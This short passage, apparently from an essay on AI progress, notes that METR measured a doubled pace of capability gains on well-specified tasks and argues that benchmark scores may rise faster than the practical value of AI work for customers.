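METR measured the doubled pace on well-specified tasks, where feedback is quickest. Benchmark scores could therefore keep accelerating while practical metrics, such as the value of the work AI does for customers, improve more slowly.
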